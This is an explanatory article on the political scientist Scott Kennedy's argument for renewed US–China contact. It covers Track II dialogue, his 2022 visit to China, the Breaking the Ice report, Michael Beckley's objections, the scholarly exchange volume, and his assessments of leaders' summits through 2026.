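# Scott Kennedy's case for US–China dialogue, including on technology and AI

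## Who Scott Kennedy is and what he argues

Scott Kennedy is an American political scientist who studies China's economy and its commercial relations with the United States. He works in Washington at a think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), where he is a senior adviser and holds the Trustee Chair in Chinese Business and Economics. Since the Covid-19 pandemic he has argued that the two countries need regular direct contact between governments and between scholars, even if they stay rivals. He approaches artificial intelligence through his work on Chinese technology policy and is not a specialist in AI safety.

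Kennedy has been travelling to China for 38 years, according to *Beyond the Hype* (2026), an interview in the magazine of the American Chamber of Commerce in China. He taught at Indiana University from 2000 to 2014, and his books include *The Business of Lobbying in China* (2005). Much of his research is on industrial policy, the subsidies and rules with which Beijing tries to build up chosen industries. His CSIS report *The Power of Innovation* (2026) draws on eight years of this research and finds that the policies have had uneven results. China does best in industries that reward gradual learning and large scale, such as electric cars and solar panels. Kennedy thinks it is as far behind in commercial aircraft as it was 15 years ago.

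The pharmaceutical industry surprised him. Price caps, corruption and weak protection of intellectual property should have held it back, yet China accounted for roughly 30% of the innovative new drugs on the world market in 2024 and 2025. Kennedy credits Chinese scientists who studied and worked abroad and then came home, so he sees the success as a product of ties with other countries rather than of self-reliance. He therefore recommends what he calls "calibrated coupling", in which Washington would keep the benefits of interdependence, such as talent and market access, while limiting risks such as technology leakage and reliance on Chinese supplies.

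He also cites a case in which cutting contact backfired. In 2019 the United States put the Chinese telecoms firm Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies. American firms then stopped discussing technology at international standards meetings that Huawei attended, for fear of breaking the law. Washington did not fully clarify the rule until 2024. By then Huawei had built its own operating system and a rival to Bluetooth, and Kennedy now fears that global standards will fragment.

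Interviews are his main method. An older biography from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), an advisory body to Congress, credits him with interviewing thousands of officials, executives, lawyers and scholars. At *A Washingtonian in Beijing* (2022), a public CSIS event held after a visit to China that autumn, he explained why he interviews people in person. He said people there worry about who may be listening online. They are guarded at a first meeting and less so by the tenth or twentieth, and in private he hears a wider range of opinion, including much heartfelt criticism of the United States. Zoom, he said, is "a nice supplement, but it's not a replacement." Because his work depends on interviews, he has a professional stake in open borders, so his case needs support from people who don't.

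### Official talks and Track II dialogue

Official talks, or Track I, are meetings between serving representatives of the two governments. Only these talks can commit a government to anything, but they are also the first thing a government suspends when it wants to show anger. Track II dialogue is non-binding and brings together scholars, former officials and other experts, usually hosted by a think tank or university. Participants can speak more candidly about sensitive subjects because they do not have to reach a public consensus, as the technology scholar Samm Sacks told NPR in *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026).

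Governments sometimes use Track II to try out ideas at little risk. China cut off direct military talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022. Sarah Beran, who was the top China official on President Biden's National Security Council at the time, told NPR that the American side used Track II meetings to suggest at what level the talks might resume and on what topics, then carried the results back into formal negotiations. Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed to restore the military talks in 2023. Beran's account is valuable because she saw this from inside the government, but she is also about to lead an organization that runs Track II dialogues. We also can't tell from her account whether the talks would have resumed anyway.

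Kennedy takes part in such meetings himself. CSIS's *U.S.-China Scholarly Exchange*, the web page of his project, lists two continuing Track II dialogues with Chinese partners, one on foreign policy and one on science and technology, which both began early in the pandemic. He told NPR that such dialogues give each side a "road map" of how the other may act and react, and can buy time or help prepare for official talks, but can't make up for a lack of leadership in the two capitals.

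### How contact shrank

The decline began before the pandemic. Paul Haenle, who worked on China in the White House under Presidents George W. Bush and Obama, reports in *Why the U.S. and Chinese Militaries Aren't Talking Much Anymore* (2021) that the two militaries held 41 exchanges in 2014 and fewer than 20 a year during Donald Trump's first term. In 2019 the Trump administration abandoned a high-level dialogue on security and diplomacy that was only two years old. In July 2020 the Chinese consulate in Houston and the American consulate in Chengdu closed within days of each other, and both governments expelled journalists.

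Covid-19 then shut the borders. Flights between the countries fell by more than 95% from 2019 to 2022, and student numbers collapsed. When Kennedy reached Beijing in 2022, the Foreign Correspondents' Club of China (FCCC) billed him as the first expert from a Washington think tank to be in the country in almost three years. Video calls did little to replace in-person contact, and An (2023), writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, also judged their results poor in *Keep the Lines of Communication Open*.

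The virus caused only part of this. Haenle notes that by August 2021, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin had tried three times to arrange talks with a senior Chinese general and failed each time. Unlike quarantine rules, which lapse when the disease does, a government's refusal to talk is a choice that more flights won't reverse.

### The argument of "America and China Need to Talk"

Kennedy set out his case in April 2023 with Wang Jisi, a scholar of US–China relations at Peking University. The two had visited each other's countries in 2022, and they published a report on the visits, *Breaking the Ice*, alongside a shorter essay in *Foreign Affairs*, *America and China Need to Talk*. In the essay, they begin their case by conceding that lost contact "is not the source of tensions" between the two countries, but argue that it makes an existing rivalry worse.

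The damage starts with what Kennedy and Wang call echo chambers, policy communities that hear mostly their own views because contact with the other side has shrunk. Each side blames the other entirely. Beijing believes Washington wants to contain China and loosen the Communist Party's hold on power, while Washington believes China took the benefits of the open world economy and then set out to undermine it. With few visitors to challenge these accounts, hawkish opinion on both sides hardened into a belief that the contest was existential. This led to fatalism, which Kennedy and Wang think reinforces itself because people who expect conflict see little point in trying to avert it.

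Echo chambers also produce misjudgments, and Taiwan is their most serious example. In 2022, quite a few Americans, including senior military officials, speculated to Wang that Beijing might have a timetable for taking the island by force. Kennedy concluded from his conversations in China that the war in Ukraine was making Beijing more cautious. Some people in the Chinese military seemed to believe that Washington was secretly goading China into an attack so that it would get bogged down, as the United States had in Vietnam.

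Such errors matter most in an emergency. In early 2023, a Chinese balloon drifted over the American mainland, the US military shot it down, and that single incident derailed an effort to stabilize relations. Kennedy and Wang argue that the lack of contact has left the relationship with hardly any margin for error, and that it also obstructs cooperation on problems such as climate change and public health.

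They proposed mostly practical remedies. They wanted flights restored to at least 80% of the pre-pandemic level by the end of 2023, easier visas, clearer rules for joint research, and access for foreign scholars to Chinese archives and databases. They also wanted legislators to resume their visits and the two governments to return to official talks without "unreasonable preconditions". None of these steps would require either side to give way on Taiwan, trade or technology.

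In *Breaking the Ice* (2023), Kennedy and Wang call direct communication "necessary, if not sufficient" for stable ties. They admit that better knowledge of the other side might confirm people's dislikes and add to tensions, but they claim that talking and listening would raise the chances of managing the differences peacefully.

### Beckley's objection

Michael Beckley, a political scientist at Tufts University, attacked the wider case for renewed engagement later the same year. In *Delusions of Détente* (2023), also a *Foreign Affairs* essay, he argues that the two countries are rivals because their vital interests collide. For instance, Taipei and Beijing can't both govern Taiwan. Talks can't remove such a conflict because it doesn't come from a misunderstanding.

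He supports this with a tally of 27 great-power rivalries since 1816, which lasted more than 50 years on average. By his count, 19 ended in war, six ended when the rivals joined forces against a common enemy, and none ended through talks. The other two, the Soviet Union's rivalries with the United States and with China, ended when the Soviet Union collapsed.

Beckley also thinks that eager diplomacy can do harm. Britain's thaw with Germany between 1911 and 1914 encouraged German hopes that Britain would stay out of a European war. Such cases reflect what political scientists call the credible commitment problem, in which a concession large enough to reassure a rival also leaves the side making it vulnerable if the rival then asks for more. If the United States stopped arming Taiwan, the military balance would shift in Beijing's favour, and no Chinese promise could fully make up for that.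 If China stood its forces down, the island might drift towards independence.

Beckley and Kennedy are closer than the titles of their essays suggest. Beckley calls diplomacy necessary but insufficient, which is almost what Kennedy and Wang said a few months earlier. In a podcast the next year, *Michael Beckley and Arne Westad on the U.S.-China Relationship* (Gluck, Beckley and colleagues, 2024), he said he was "certainly not against engagement" and that the danger lay in major concessions, such as giving up Taiwan. Kennedy already grants that talks won't end the rivalry when he calls them "not sufficient". The count of 27 rivalries therefore does little to weaken Kennedy's case, because it covers how rivalries end but not whether contact made them less dangerous while they lasted. Beckley considers a cold war the best available outcome. Westad, a historian at Yale, replied on the same podcast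 that a mix of deterrence and reassurance had helped keep the last cold war from becoming an open war.

Kennedy and Beckley still disagree about how much of the danger comes from error. When the Fudan University scholar Wei Zongyou argued that engagement at least prevents misunderstandings, Beckley answered, in US-China Perception Monitor's *Chinese Experts on 'Delusions of Détente'* (2023), that the two countries "see each other clearly and dislike what they see". The conversations about Taiwan are evidence against Beckley's view. American officers who feared a Chinese attack were probably not trying to provoke one, so the people in China's military who suspected a trap had probably misread them. Countries can have a real conflict of interests and also make dangerous mistakes about each other's intentions. But Kennedy's contacts may be too far from power to know much about Xi's plans for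 Taiwan, which weakens his evidence. As he said at the CSIS event, in 2022 they could only guess who would join the Party's top leadership that October.

Beckley's point about China's willingness to talk is stronger. In the same exchange with the Chinese scholars, he noted that Beijing had just turned down an American offer of military communications, probably because it thought they would help preserve a territorial status quo that it wants to change. Some Chinese experts had told Haenle something similar in 2021. They thought uncertainty helped China deter the United States, so they didn't welcome talks that would reduce it. If that is the official view, Beijing refused deliberately and will do so again whenever it finds that useful. The agreement to resume military talks, weeks after Beckley wrote, shows that Beijing can change its position, but the talks may not survive the next crisis.

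Talking is also harder to separate from conceding than Kennedy's practical list implies, because dropping a precondition is itself a small concession. Wang has since gone further than the 2023 essay. According to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (NCUSCR), he and the American scholar David Lampton argued in 2026 that the two powers should make room for each other in the international system and in regional security arrangements. That is much closer to the accommodation Beckley warns against, and Kennedy did not sign it.

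### What would count as evidence

The easiest test of Kennedy's argument is whether visitors learn things through contact that they could not have learned from a distance and that later events bear out. A harder test is whether a change in policy can be traced to a meeting, as Beran traces the shape of the restored military talks to Track II.

Fewer and milder crises are the most important result of dialogue and the hardest to establish, partly because incidents that officials settle quietly seldom reach the news. Haenle gives an example from his time in the White House. In 2009 Chinese fishing vessels harassed an American naval ship, the *Impeccable*, and direct dialogue with the Chinese military helped resolve the incident. He contrasts this with the 2001 collision between an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter, when working-level channels did not calm matters and the two countries'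 leaders had to step in. Timing also makes the effect of dialogue hard to judge. Beckley observes that rivals tend to build guardrails in good times or just after a scare, so a quiet year with many meetings proves little, because the meetings may have been a result of the quiet. The best evidence comes from cases where contact came before the quiet, or where someone used a channel that stayed open during a crisis.

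## What his visits and scholarly exchanges showed

Kennedy and Wang planned their exchange in late 2021 from their offices in Washington and Beijing. Each would spend several weeks in the other's country, meet as many people as he could and report what he heard. They wanted to show that in-person research was still possible and worth the trouble. Their reports are the most direct evidence for Kennedy's argument.

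### The 2022 exchange

Wang went first, spending five weeks in Washington, New York and Boston in February and March 2022, and was there when Russia invaded Ukraine. Kennedy set off in early April, but Shanghai went into lockdown, so he visited Taiwan, South Korea and Japan instead. In August the Chinese government cancelled his next flight because of Covid cases on earlier ones. He landed in Beijing on 7 September, spent ten days confined to a hotel room, and then worked in Beijing and Shanghai until 17 October. In CSIS's *China Travelogue Series #1*, he counts more than 160 days between first leaving home and getting out of quarantine. Before the pandemic the journey had been routine, and Han reports in *Being there* that Kennedy made it six times in 2019.

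Kennedy met officials, executives, scholars, journalists and foreign diplomats. Some people had warned him that nobody would want to see an American, but few turned him down. Vice Foreign Minister Xie Feng met him on 8 October and, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2022), encouraged think tank scholars from both countries to meet more often. Amber Wang noted at the time, in *US expert on China aims to 'crack open' echo chambers, renew relations*, that few American academics had seen such a senior official in person since the pandemic began. In a speech to European businesspeople in Beijing, Kennedy said he had come to "open up a crack in their echo chamber" and then hoped to do the same at home.

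### What he learned in China

Among other things, Kennedy was surprised to learn that Beijing had cleaned up its air and rivers and that so many companies were making electric cars. He could have learned both from published statistics, so these discoveries do little to support his argument. His private conversations are better evidence, because the state controls China's media and disagreement among its experts rarely appears in print.

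One such disagreement was over Russia. Most of the Chinese elites he met blamed NATO's expansion for the war in Ukraine, but he told the audience at CSIS that some questioned how closely Xi had aligned China with Moscow. He and Wang wrote in the *Foreign Affairs* essay that several thought Beijing had turned a Russian strategic blunder into a Chinese one. People were also divided over whether China could overcome American restrictions on technology.

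On earlier trips, Kennedy's dinner companions had some information, or at least good rumours, about who was rising in the Party. This time his contacts did not know who its next leaders would be. People he knew in Shanghai were then surprised when Li Qiang, their own city's Party chief, emerged as the likely next premier. It takes years of visits to notice such a change, and the change is a reason to distrust confident foreign reports about what the Party leadership intends.

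Kennedy also heard several theories about why China had not imported Western mRNA vaccines. Most people who blamed politics cited nationalism or Xi's wish to keep control over society. A couple thought the leadership feared that Western governments would cut off cooperation halfway through a vaccination campaign, and they pointed to American export controls as grounds for that fear. These people were speculating about decisions they had no part in, but they raised a possible side effect of export controls that an analyst in Washington would probably not have considered.

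On 15 November 2022, Kennedy told the CSIS audience that many people were complaining about Zero-Covid, China's policy of stopping all transmission through mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns. He also said Shanghai was still traumatized by its lockdown that spring. Protests broke out across the country within weeks. This is a rare case where his impressions can be checked against events, and he had read the public mood correctly, although Shanghai residents had also been posting their complaints publicly online.

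Kennedy was wrong about how the government would end Zero-Covid. Everyone he met expected the policy to last for some time and then fade over six to twelve months, and he expected a gradual exit too, but the leadership dropped it within days that December. "How wrong all of us were," he wrote in CSIS's *China Travelogue #2*. The trip was therefore a much better guide to what educated people in two cities thought than to what their leaders would do next. His conclusion that the war in Ukraine had made Beijing more cautious about Taiwan is a judgement about the leadership, so it deserves less confidence than his reports of private opinion.

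All the Americans Wang spoke to on his visit thought both countries were responsible for the decline in relations, according to the South China Morning Post's *US and China urged to boost exchanges to stop further fraying* (2023). That is milder than the one-sided blame that he and Kennedy describe as the prevailing view in Washington. Perhaps Americans were more balanced in private than in public, which would support the two scholars' case for meeting in person. But Americans who make time for a visiting Chinese scholar may also be more balanced than most. In China, people told Kennedy even in private that the United States was wholly at fault.

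### "Breaking the Ice" and its five proposals

In *Breaking the Ice*, Kennedy and Wang drew on these impressions to argue that as contact shrinks, echo chambers form and each side assumes the worst about the other's motives. These assumptions lead governments to adopt harsher policies, and the other side retaliates. Cancelling meetings is an easy way to retaliate, so contact shrinks further.

After Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, Beijing suspended military channels and talks on climate change and drug trafficking. After a Chinese balloon appeared over the United States, Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a February 2023 trip to Beijing. Kennedy and Wang criticized both governments. They wrote that Washington had signalled that dialogue could happen only when there was no crisis, while Beijing complained that American talk of "strategic competition" had spoiled the atmosphere for it.

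It is harder to document that bad assumptions led to harsher policy. Trump began the trade war and the sanctions on Huawei in his first term, when Kennedy and many others were still travelling to China freely, so ample contact did not prevent them. Kennedy and Wang's argument requires only that isolation sped up the decline, but even for that they rely mostly on the mood they found in the two capitals. They do not identify a decision that better contact would have changed.

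They ended the report with five proposals, which partly overlap with the remedies in their essay. The South China Morning Post, which did not number them, described calls for the two governments to:

- commit themselves to restoring direct connections across the two societies
- process visas faster and bring back direct flights
- resume in-person academic relations in full, with many steps possible at once or within a few months
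- return to regular talks between the executive branches, add a "Track 1.5" dialogue that mixes officials with outside experts, and allow visits by legislators and local governments
- end the limits on the number of journalists from the other country and on their reporting

Kennedy presented the report in Washington on 17 April 2023. Xu (2023) reported in *Scholars call for more travel to boost US-China ties*, an article for the state-run *China Daily*, that only 12 flights a week were then operating in each direction. American airlines could no longer fly over Russia and did not want to compete on longer routes with Chinese airlines that could. Kennedy said this would be a serious obstacle in normal times, but that the governments should treat the shortage as an emergency. He also wanted members of Congress to travel, and thought sending the sceptics might be even more important than sending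 those who already favoured better relations.

Congress has hardly taken up the idea. According to figures Kennedy compiled, 177 American lawmakers went to China in 59 delegations between 2010 and 2019. Such trips have largely stopped since 2020, as the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported in March.

### The conferences of 2023

Kennedy had hoped to be back in China in the first quarter of 2023, but the project's next visit came in July, when 12 scholars from the United States met 17 Chinese scholars behind closed doors at Peking University. Most had not met colleagues from the other country in person for three and a half years. In October, 12 scholars from Chinese institutions and 18 from American ones met at CSIS in Washington to discuss fieldwork, student exchanges, joint research and how to handle national security concerns. Kennedy and his co-host Yu Tiejun, who heads the Peking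 University institute that Wang founded, recall that the scholars disagreed as much within each national group as between the two.

Both conferences gave the visitors access to officials. Zhuang's *China-US relations* reports that in Washington the Chinese group heard from Sarah Beran of the National Security Council and Daniel Kritenbrink, the State Department's senior official for East Asia. People from the Defense Department, Congress and the semiconductor industry's trade association also took part. Xinhua's *China experts in U.S. encouraged to contribute to bilateral ties* (2023) reported that Xie Feng, by then China's ambassador to the United States, received nearly 30 of the scholars at his embassy.

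### "U.S.-China Scholarly Recoupling"

Kennedy edited the participants' essays into a 27-chapter volume, which CSIS published in March 2024. Its main conclusion is that the two countries have avoided a complete break in scholarly ties, but both governments hold exchange back by treating every part of the relationship as a security matter. The contributors call this "over-securitization", meaning restrictions on scholarship that stem from heightened fear of security threats.

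Every participant complained about obstacles to scholarly exchange. Governments refuse visas, and visiting scholars risk interrogation or detention. Researchers who get in find it harder to arrange interviews, enter archives or take data out of the country. Some topics are difficult to discuss at conferences, scholars have less room to publish independent views, and universities struggle to agree on contracts for joint work.

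The volume describes these obstacles better than it measures them. Kennedy (2024) acknowledges in *U.S.-China Scholarly Recoupling* that official American figures showed no rise in visa refusals. He relies instead on reports from applicants and universities that delays and requests for more information were effectively shutting out a high percentage of Chinese applicants in science and engineering. The fall in the number of American students in China is clearer, from more than 11,000 in 2018 to fewer than 400 in October 2022, according to an estimate Kennedy was given in China. But the border was still largely closed at that low point, so the figure is weak evidence of the effect of security rules.

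Contributors disagree about how much exchange is worth under these conditions. Jie Dalei of Peking University argues that it has reduced misperceptions about each side's intentions, and Scott Rozelle of Stanford documents losses in research output as ties shrank. Others think the constraints limit the value of exchange for now, and some worry that scholars are censoring themselves to keep their access. Kennedy places the chapters by Wang and Yu, his two main Chinese partners, in this more doubtful group. According to the South China Morning Post's *China's approach to US relations now dominated by focus*, Wang warns in his essay that growing sensitivity about history, culture and ethnic relations is making academic cooperation harder. Kennedy's decision to publish these doubts counts in the volume's favour, since people who have built careers on exchange might be expected to play them down.

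In the closing chapter, Kennedy argues that scholarly ties contribute to national security because they strengthen a country's science and medicine, correct mistakes about the other side's capabilities and intentions, and build networks of people who can help in a crisis. Officials tend to overlook this contribution and accept the ties only so long as they don't endanger security. A government can therefore harm its own security by blocking useful exchange as well as by permitting dangerous exchange. He concludes that the two countries should pursue "calibrated coupling", the approach he later recommended for trade and technology.

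He divides the remedies among those who would have to carry them out:

- **Governments.** Washington should stop refusing whole categories of science applicants and should restore the Fulbright exchange programme with China, which it suspended in 2020 over Beijing's actions in Hong Kong. Beijing should address Americans' fear of detention and exit bans, so that the State Department could ease the travel warning in force in early 2024. The two governments should also renew the Science and Technology Agreement.
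- **Universities and think tanks.** They should publish their agreements with Chinese partners, give staff and students legal and practical support, and protect the academic freedom of Chinese students on American campuses.
- **Academic disciplines and journals.** Other associations could follow the American Economic Association, which requires authors in its journals to obtain data legally, document them and make them available.
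- **Scholars.** They should know the law in both countries and "proceed with care", since the rules on data will stay ambiguous.

### How far the visits can be trusted

Kennedy travelled to China in 2022 on terms its government set. It had suspended ordinary visas, so he needed Chinese colleagues to help him get a visa. Peking University arranged a better quarantine hotel than most arrivals got, and someone escorted him whenever he was on its campus. He could work and give interviews freely, but supposed that "someone had to consciously decide to let me do my job". A government that admits very few visitors can choose people who are likely to go home and argue for more contact.

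Kennedy still had conversations that no official would have arranged to impress an American guest. A professor in Shanghai told him about an elderly colleague who starved during the lockdown because they couldn't use a phone to order food. Others told him that Xi liked Zero-Covid because it tightened the Party's control over society. The selection of visitors probably affected who got into the country more than what people told them once they were there.

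Kennedy found even guarded conversations useful, including a meeting at which one participant began about ten sentences in a row with "Xi Jinping says". In the 2024 volume, he argues that a single meeting may yield little, but that the value grows with repetition and that interviews complement other sources. This is a good defence of fieldwork, but it doesn't solve the problem of selection, because returning often to the same willing contacts won't reveal what the unwilling ones think.

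A Chinese friend of several decades was blunter, telling Kennedy there was no longer any reason to visit Washington because everything was online and the State Department would only read out its talking points. Kennedy replies in the closing chapter that conversation seems to correct Chinese misunderstandings of American policy better than Western written material does. He bases this on experience, and nobody in the project tested it by, for example, asking participants for their views before and after a meeting.

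The largest gap in Kennedy's case is the step from understanding to policy. At the launch of *Breaking the Ice*, he conceded that the effect of diplomacy is "hard to measure" from day to day, but said that it matters a great deal over time and that everyone could see where relations were heading without it. That last point assumes what he needs to show, which is that the lack of diplomacy made relations worse. They might have worsened for other reasons while contact happened to be low.

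### Whether Track II dialogue reaches governments

Mike Gallagher, a former Republican congressman, dismissed diplomacy with China as "zombie engagement", meaning continued talk that produces nothing. The New York Times opinion article *Why More U.S. Officials Should Go to China* answers that dialogue at least yields clues about Chinese thinking and personal ties that may help in a crisis. It also cites a congressional delegation that Senator Chuck Schumer led in 2023. The senators pressed Xi about the chemicals used to make fentanyl, and Beijing later promised to do more, though a broader diplomatic effort was under way at the same time. The senators were also serving politicians, who have a standing that scholars lack.

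Scholars do get access to officials. When Wang visited the United States in October 2024, he met Kurt Campbell, then deputy secretary of state, and officials from the Pentagon and the White House, according to Pekingnology's *Wang Jisi's public advice for China's foreign policy*. He returned in spring 2026 at the invitation of CSIS and two other American hosts, according to *Professor Wang Jisi Visits the United States* (Zhao, 2026). Busy officials presumably found him worth hearing, but we can't tell from a list of meetings whether they did anything differently afterwards.

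The best-reported case of unofficial talks feeding into official ones comes from late 2023. In early November, a week before Biden met Xi near San Francisco, half a dozen of America's most senior retired officers met retired Chinese officers of similar rank in Beijing. The Americans included a former NATO supreme commander and a former director of the National Security Agency. The Wire China reported that Pentagon and White House officials had asked them to sound out the Chinese side. At their summit, Biden and Xi agreed to restore military talks.

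This fits Beran's account of how the White House used Track II before those talks resumed. It also connects a particular meeting to a request from officials and to a negotiation that followed, and Kennedy's own project lacks evidence of this kind. Beran spoke to the Chinese scholars at the CSIS conference only weeks before the summit, but there is no sign that she used them to carry messages.

In the military case, though, the American government already wanted to resume the talks and used the retired officers to find out how Beijing might respond. This supports a modest version of Kennedy's claim, that unofficial contact helps willing governments prepare for talks, but it does not show that such contact can make an unwilling government talk. Kennedy cites a count of more than 40 Track II dialogues running in early 2024, but reports of officials using them this directly are rare. That is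 partly to be expected, since a back channel would soon stop being useful if the press covered it regularly.

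## What leaders' meetings achieved, in his judgment

Scholars and retired officers can carry ideas between Washington and Beijing, but the largest commitments come from the two countries' leaders. Kennedy has followed the leaders' meetings closely since 2022, so readers can compare what he expected with what each meeting produced.

### Bali and the balloon

Biden and Xi met in Bali on 14 November 2022, their first in-person meeting since Biden became president. CSIS lists an article Kennedy published in *Foreign Policy* that day, headlined "Xi-Biden Meeting May Help End China's Destructive Isolation".

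The two leaders agreed that Secretary of State Blinken would visit China early the next year. They also told senior officials to resume work on climate change, debt relief and food security, and repeated that nobody should ever fight a nuclear war. China's physical isolation ended soon afterwards, but mainly because Beijing abandoned Zero-Covid in December and reopened its borders in January. Blinken's trip was therefore the best early test of whether the Bali meeting had changed anything.

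On 2 February 2023 the Pentagon announced that it was tracking a Chinese surveillance balloon over Montana. Beijing expressed regret and said it was a weather balloon that had blown off course. Blinken called off his trip on 3 February, hours before he was due to leave, and the next day an American fighter shot the balloon down off South Carolina. Defense Secretary Austin immediately asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, but Beijing refused. Within two days, each government had called off or refused talks that might have helped to calm the incident.

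Kennedy responded on 8 February with a commentary, "Trial Balloon: Balancing Multiple Goals in U.S.-China Relations". The balloon affair supports his and Wang's warning about the thin margin for error. It also shows how little a summit can do on its own, since Biden and Xi had met less than three months before. Beckley could add that more channels would not have helped much, because Beijing had a telephone line and chose not to use it. But the freeze was fairly short. Blinken reached Beijing in June, and no worse clash happened before then.

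### California and the working groups

The two governments prepared much more thoroughly for the next meeting. The American treasury and commerce secretaries followed Blinken to Beijing that summer, and officials set up working groups on economic, financial and commercial issues. When Biden and Xi met south of San Francisco on 15 November 2023, they agreed to restore military talks, set up a working group on illegal drugs, add passenger flights and begin government talks on AI. Kennedy and Wang's list from April had included official talks and more flights, although flights remained far below the level they had asked for.

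Kennedy's commentary of 3 January 2024 was titled "U.S.-China Relations in 2024: Managing Competition without Conflict". The title describes a modest goal, which is to keep the competition peaceful rather than end it.

Jordan Schneider, who runs the newsletter and podcast *ChinaTalk*, is less impressed by such results and thinks restarting working groups brings no breakthrough. He has a point about the California meeting, which partly returned the two governments to where they had been before August 2022. China got credit for ending a suspension it had imposed.

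The restored groups were more useful than Schneider's criticism suggests. The drug group first met in January 2024, and that September China placed controls on three chemicals used to make fentanyl. The two defence ministers met in Singapore at the end of May, only a week after China held large military exercises around Taiwan, whereas a crisis over the island in 2022 had ended such contact. But in July 2024 Beijing suspended talks on nuclear arms control in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. None of this was a breakthrough, but the chemical controls would probably have been harder to get without a working group.

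### From trade war to truce

In October 2024 Kennedy warned in *Foreign Policy* that markets were "underpricing" the possibility of an economic war between the United States and China. Trump returned to office and by April 2025 had raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 145%. When negotiators met in Geneva in May, the headline on another Kennedy article was a warning not to expect a trade deal. Within days the negotiators agreed to suspend most of the new tariffs, a better result than the headline implied, though not a trade deal.

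Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, that October. The German Marshall Fund's *The Trump-Xi Summit* describes a few modest agreements that undid two months of retaliation and returned trade relations to where they were before September. The leaders agreed to a one-year truce that capped tariffs and was meant to keep China exporting rare earths. China dominates the supply of these metals, which are used in magnets, motors and weapons.

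### "A grand bargain on China's terms"

In May 2026 Trump went to Beijing for the first summit there in almost a decade. Kennedy gave his verdict on 15 May in a live discussion, CSIS's *What did the Trump-Xi Summit Achieve?* (2026), while Trump was still flying home and neither government had published a full account. The likely results were close to what he had outlined on the same programme a few weeks earlier:

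- Chinese airlines would order about 200 Boeing aircraft, against a rumoured 500, with no deliveries until about 2030.
- China would buy at least $10 billion of American farm goods.
- A new board of trade would start by looking for about $30 billion of goods on which to lower tariffs.
- A board of investment would provide a framework for considering Chinese investment, with no specific deals.

Kennedy described the boards as mostly "old wine, new bottles". He said earlier administrations had run similar committees, and this one needed a new name for them to make them look like a major breakthrough. He called the summit "a grand bargain on China's terms" because Beijing had given up very little and did not have to discuss industrial policy or global trade imbalances. A year earlier Washington was using tariffs to try to force fundamental change on China, and now the two countries were "back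 at stability".

Others also thought the results were thin. Semafor's *Good vibes, but little substance after China summit* (2026) described the deals as smaller than expected or vague. *A Summit of Equals*, a column from Kennedy's think tank, CSIS, concluded that Washington had largely given up on old complaints such as barriers to market access.

Kennedy's verdict was partly wrong because he counted an extension of the Busan truce among China's gains, although he had said only that it was probable. China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists the extension as still under negotiation, along with any guarantee on rare earths. On 19 May Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States was "not in a rush to extend" the truce, and a day later China's commerce ministry said an extension would serve both countries. Washington had therefore held back something Beijing wanted, and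 the bargain was less one-sided than Kennedy judged on the day.

### Where his colleagues disagreed

Edgard Kagan, a CSIS colleague who had handled East Asia on the National Security Council, joined Kennedy in the discussion. He agreed that China had offered little that was new, but he saw more value in the board of trade. Earlier committees were meant to open up China's market, whereas this one would openly manage trade and check that both governments carried out their promises. The earlier committees were also supposed to follow up on promises, but had done it badly. Kagan thought more frequent meetings between the leaders might give the new board more force.

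He also noticed that Xi was now using the terms "competition" and "strategic stability". Beijing used to reject the first in official documents and had turned down American requests for talks on the second. The change brought Xi closer to a framework that Washington had sought for up to 20 years. Kagan thought both leaders had got what they wanted.

Bonny Lin, who directs the China Power Project at CSIS, said the United States hadn't given away much either. She disliked hearing the summit called "pageantry", because Trump and Xi were trying to rebuild a relationship and she saw value in the meeting itself. In CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), she and Kagan argue that Beijing had economic problems at home and wanted to gain time and prevent new tariffs and export controls.

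They disagreed most sharply about Trump. Ronald Reagan came home from China in 1984 saying the "so-called communist" country was moving towards capitalism, and later presidents tried to encourage that. Kennedy called Trump's visit the "bookend" to Reagan's, because Washington no longer expects China to change. He added that Trump's illiberal way of governing and his views on the state's role in the economy had moved closer to Beijing's, and that this explained why the two sides were so comfortable with each other.

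"I really don't agree with you, Scott," Lin replied. She said that Xi had purged people who did not align with him, that nothing comparable had happened in the United States, and that Trump had raised human rights in Beijing. Kennedy then said he did not mean that a multiparty democracy and an authoritarian state were converging. Kagan had some sympathy for his view but pointed out that the Biden administration had already accepted that it could not change China.

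Kennedy also called the emphasis on the leaders' friendship "vastly overstated". He said Trump may believe in personal diplomacy, but for Xi it is a means to an end. The discussion of Taiwan supports his view. Kennedy asked whether Trump could have pressed Xi about China's growing military operations around the island. Lin saw no sign that Beijing would reduce them, and said Chinese participants would not consider it even in Track II conversations. Those conversations at least showed the Americans which position China would not change, which is useful to know before a summit.

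### How he judges a commitment

Kennedy proposed checking whether China kept its word in areas where outsiders could see the result. His first example was rare earths, where companies he had spoken to in China said that most, but not all, of them were getting supplies, and that they could not be sure of supplies from one month to the next. He would count the Boeing orders as real once Chinese airlines had announced them and paid deposits. He also wanted to see restraint in cyberspace under the new AI arrangement. Otherwise, he said, China's talk of cooperation was "just empty phrases".

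Lin suggested a different test: whether China would help reopen the Strait of Hormuz during the war with Iran. Kagan thought that case too extreme and preferred to watch how China treated American companies and how its forces behaved in the South China Sea and along the Indian border. Analysts less closely tied to exchange with China think similarly. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) predicts that future engagement will be about managing tensions and "testing commitments" rather than resolving the main conflicts.

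Anyone can use Kennedy's tests, but they apply almost entirely to China. He noted that the United States was holding off on new chip controls and that nobody knew how long this would last, but he did not include that restraint among the promises to watch. A Chinese scholar using his method would probably have started with it.

### Washington and Shenzhen

Xi went to the White House on 24 September 2026. Six days earlier, in *The U.S.-China Summit* (2026), Kennedy predicted that the meeting would probably prolong the period of stability. He also argued that its ambitions were small compared with the world's problems, and that this was a sign of a growing vacuum in global leadership.

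He was right about the stability, but only barely. Feng (2026) reported in *Takeaways from the Trump-Xi state visit* that the United States said the truce would continue for two more months, moving its expiry from November to about January. The delegations gave no important details about the Boeing order or the farm purchases, and neither board had been formed four months after the Beijing summit. By Kennedy's standard, the main economic promises made in May remained unproven.

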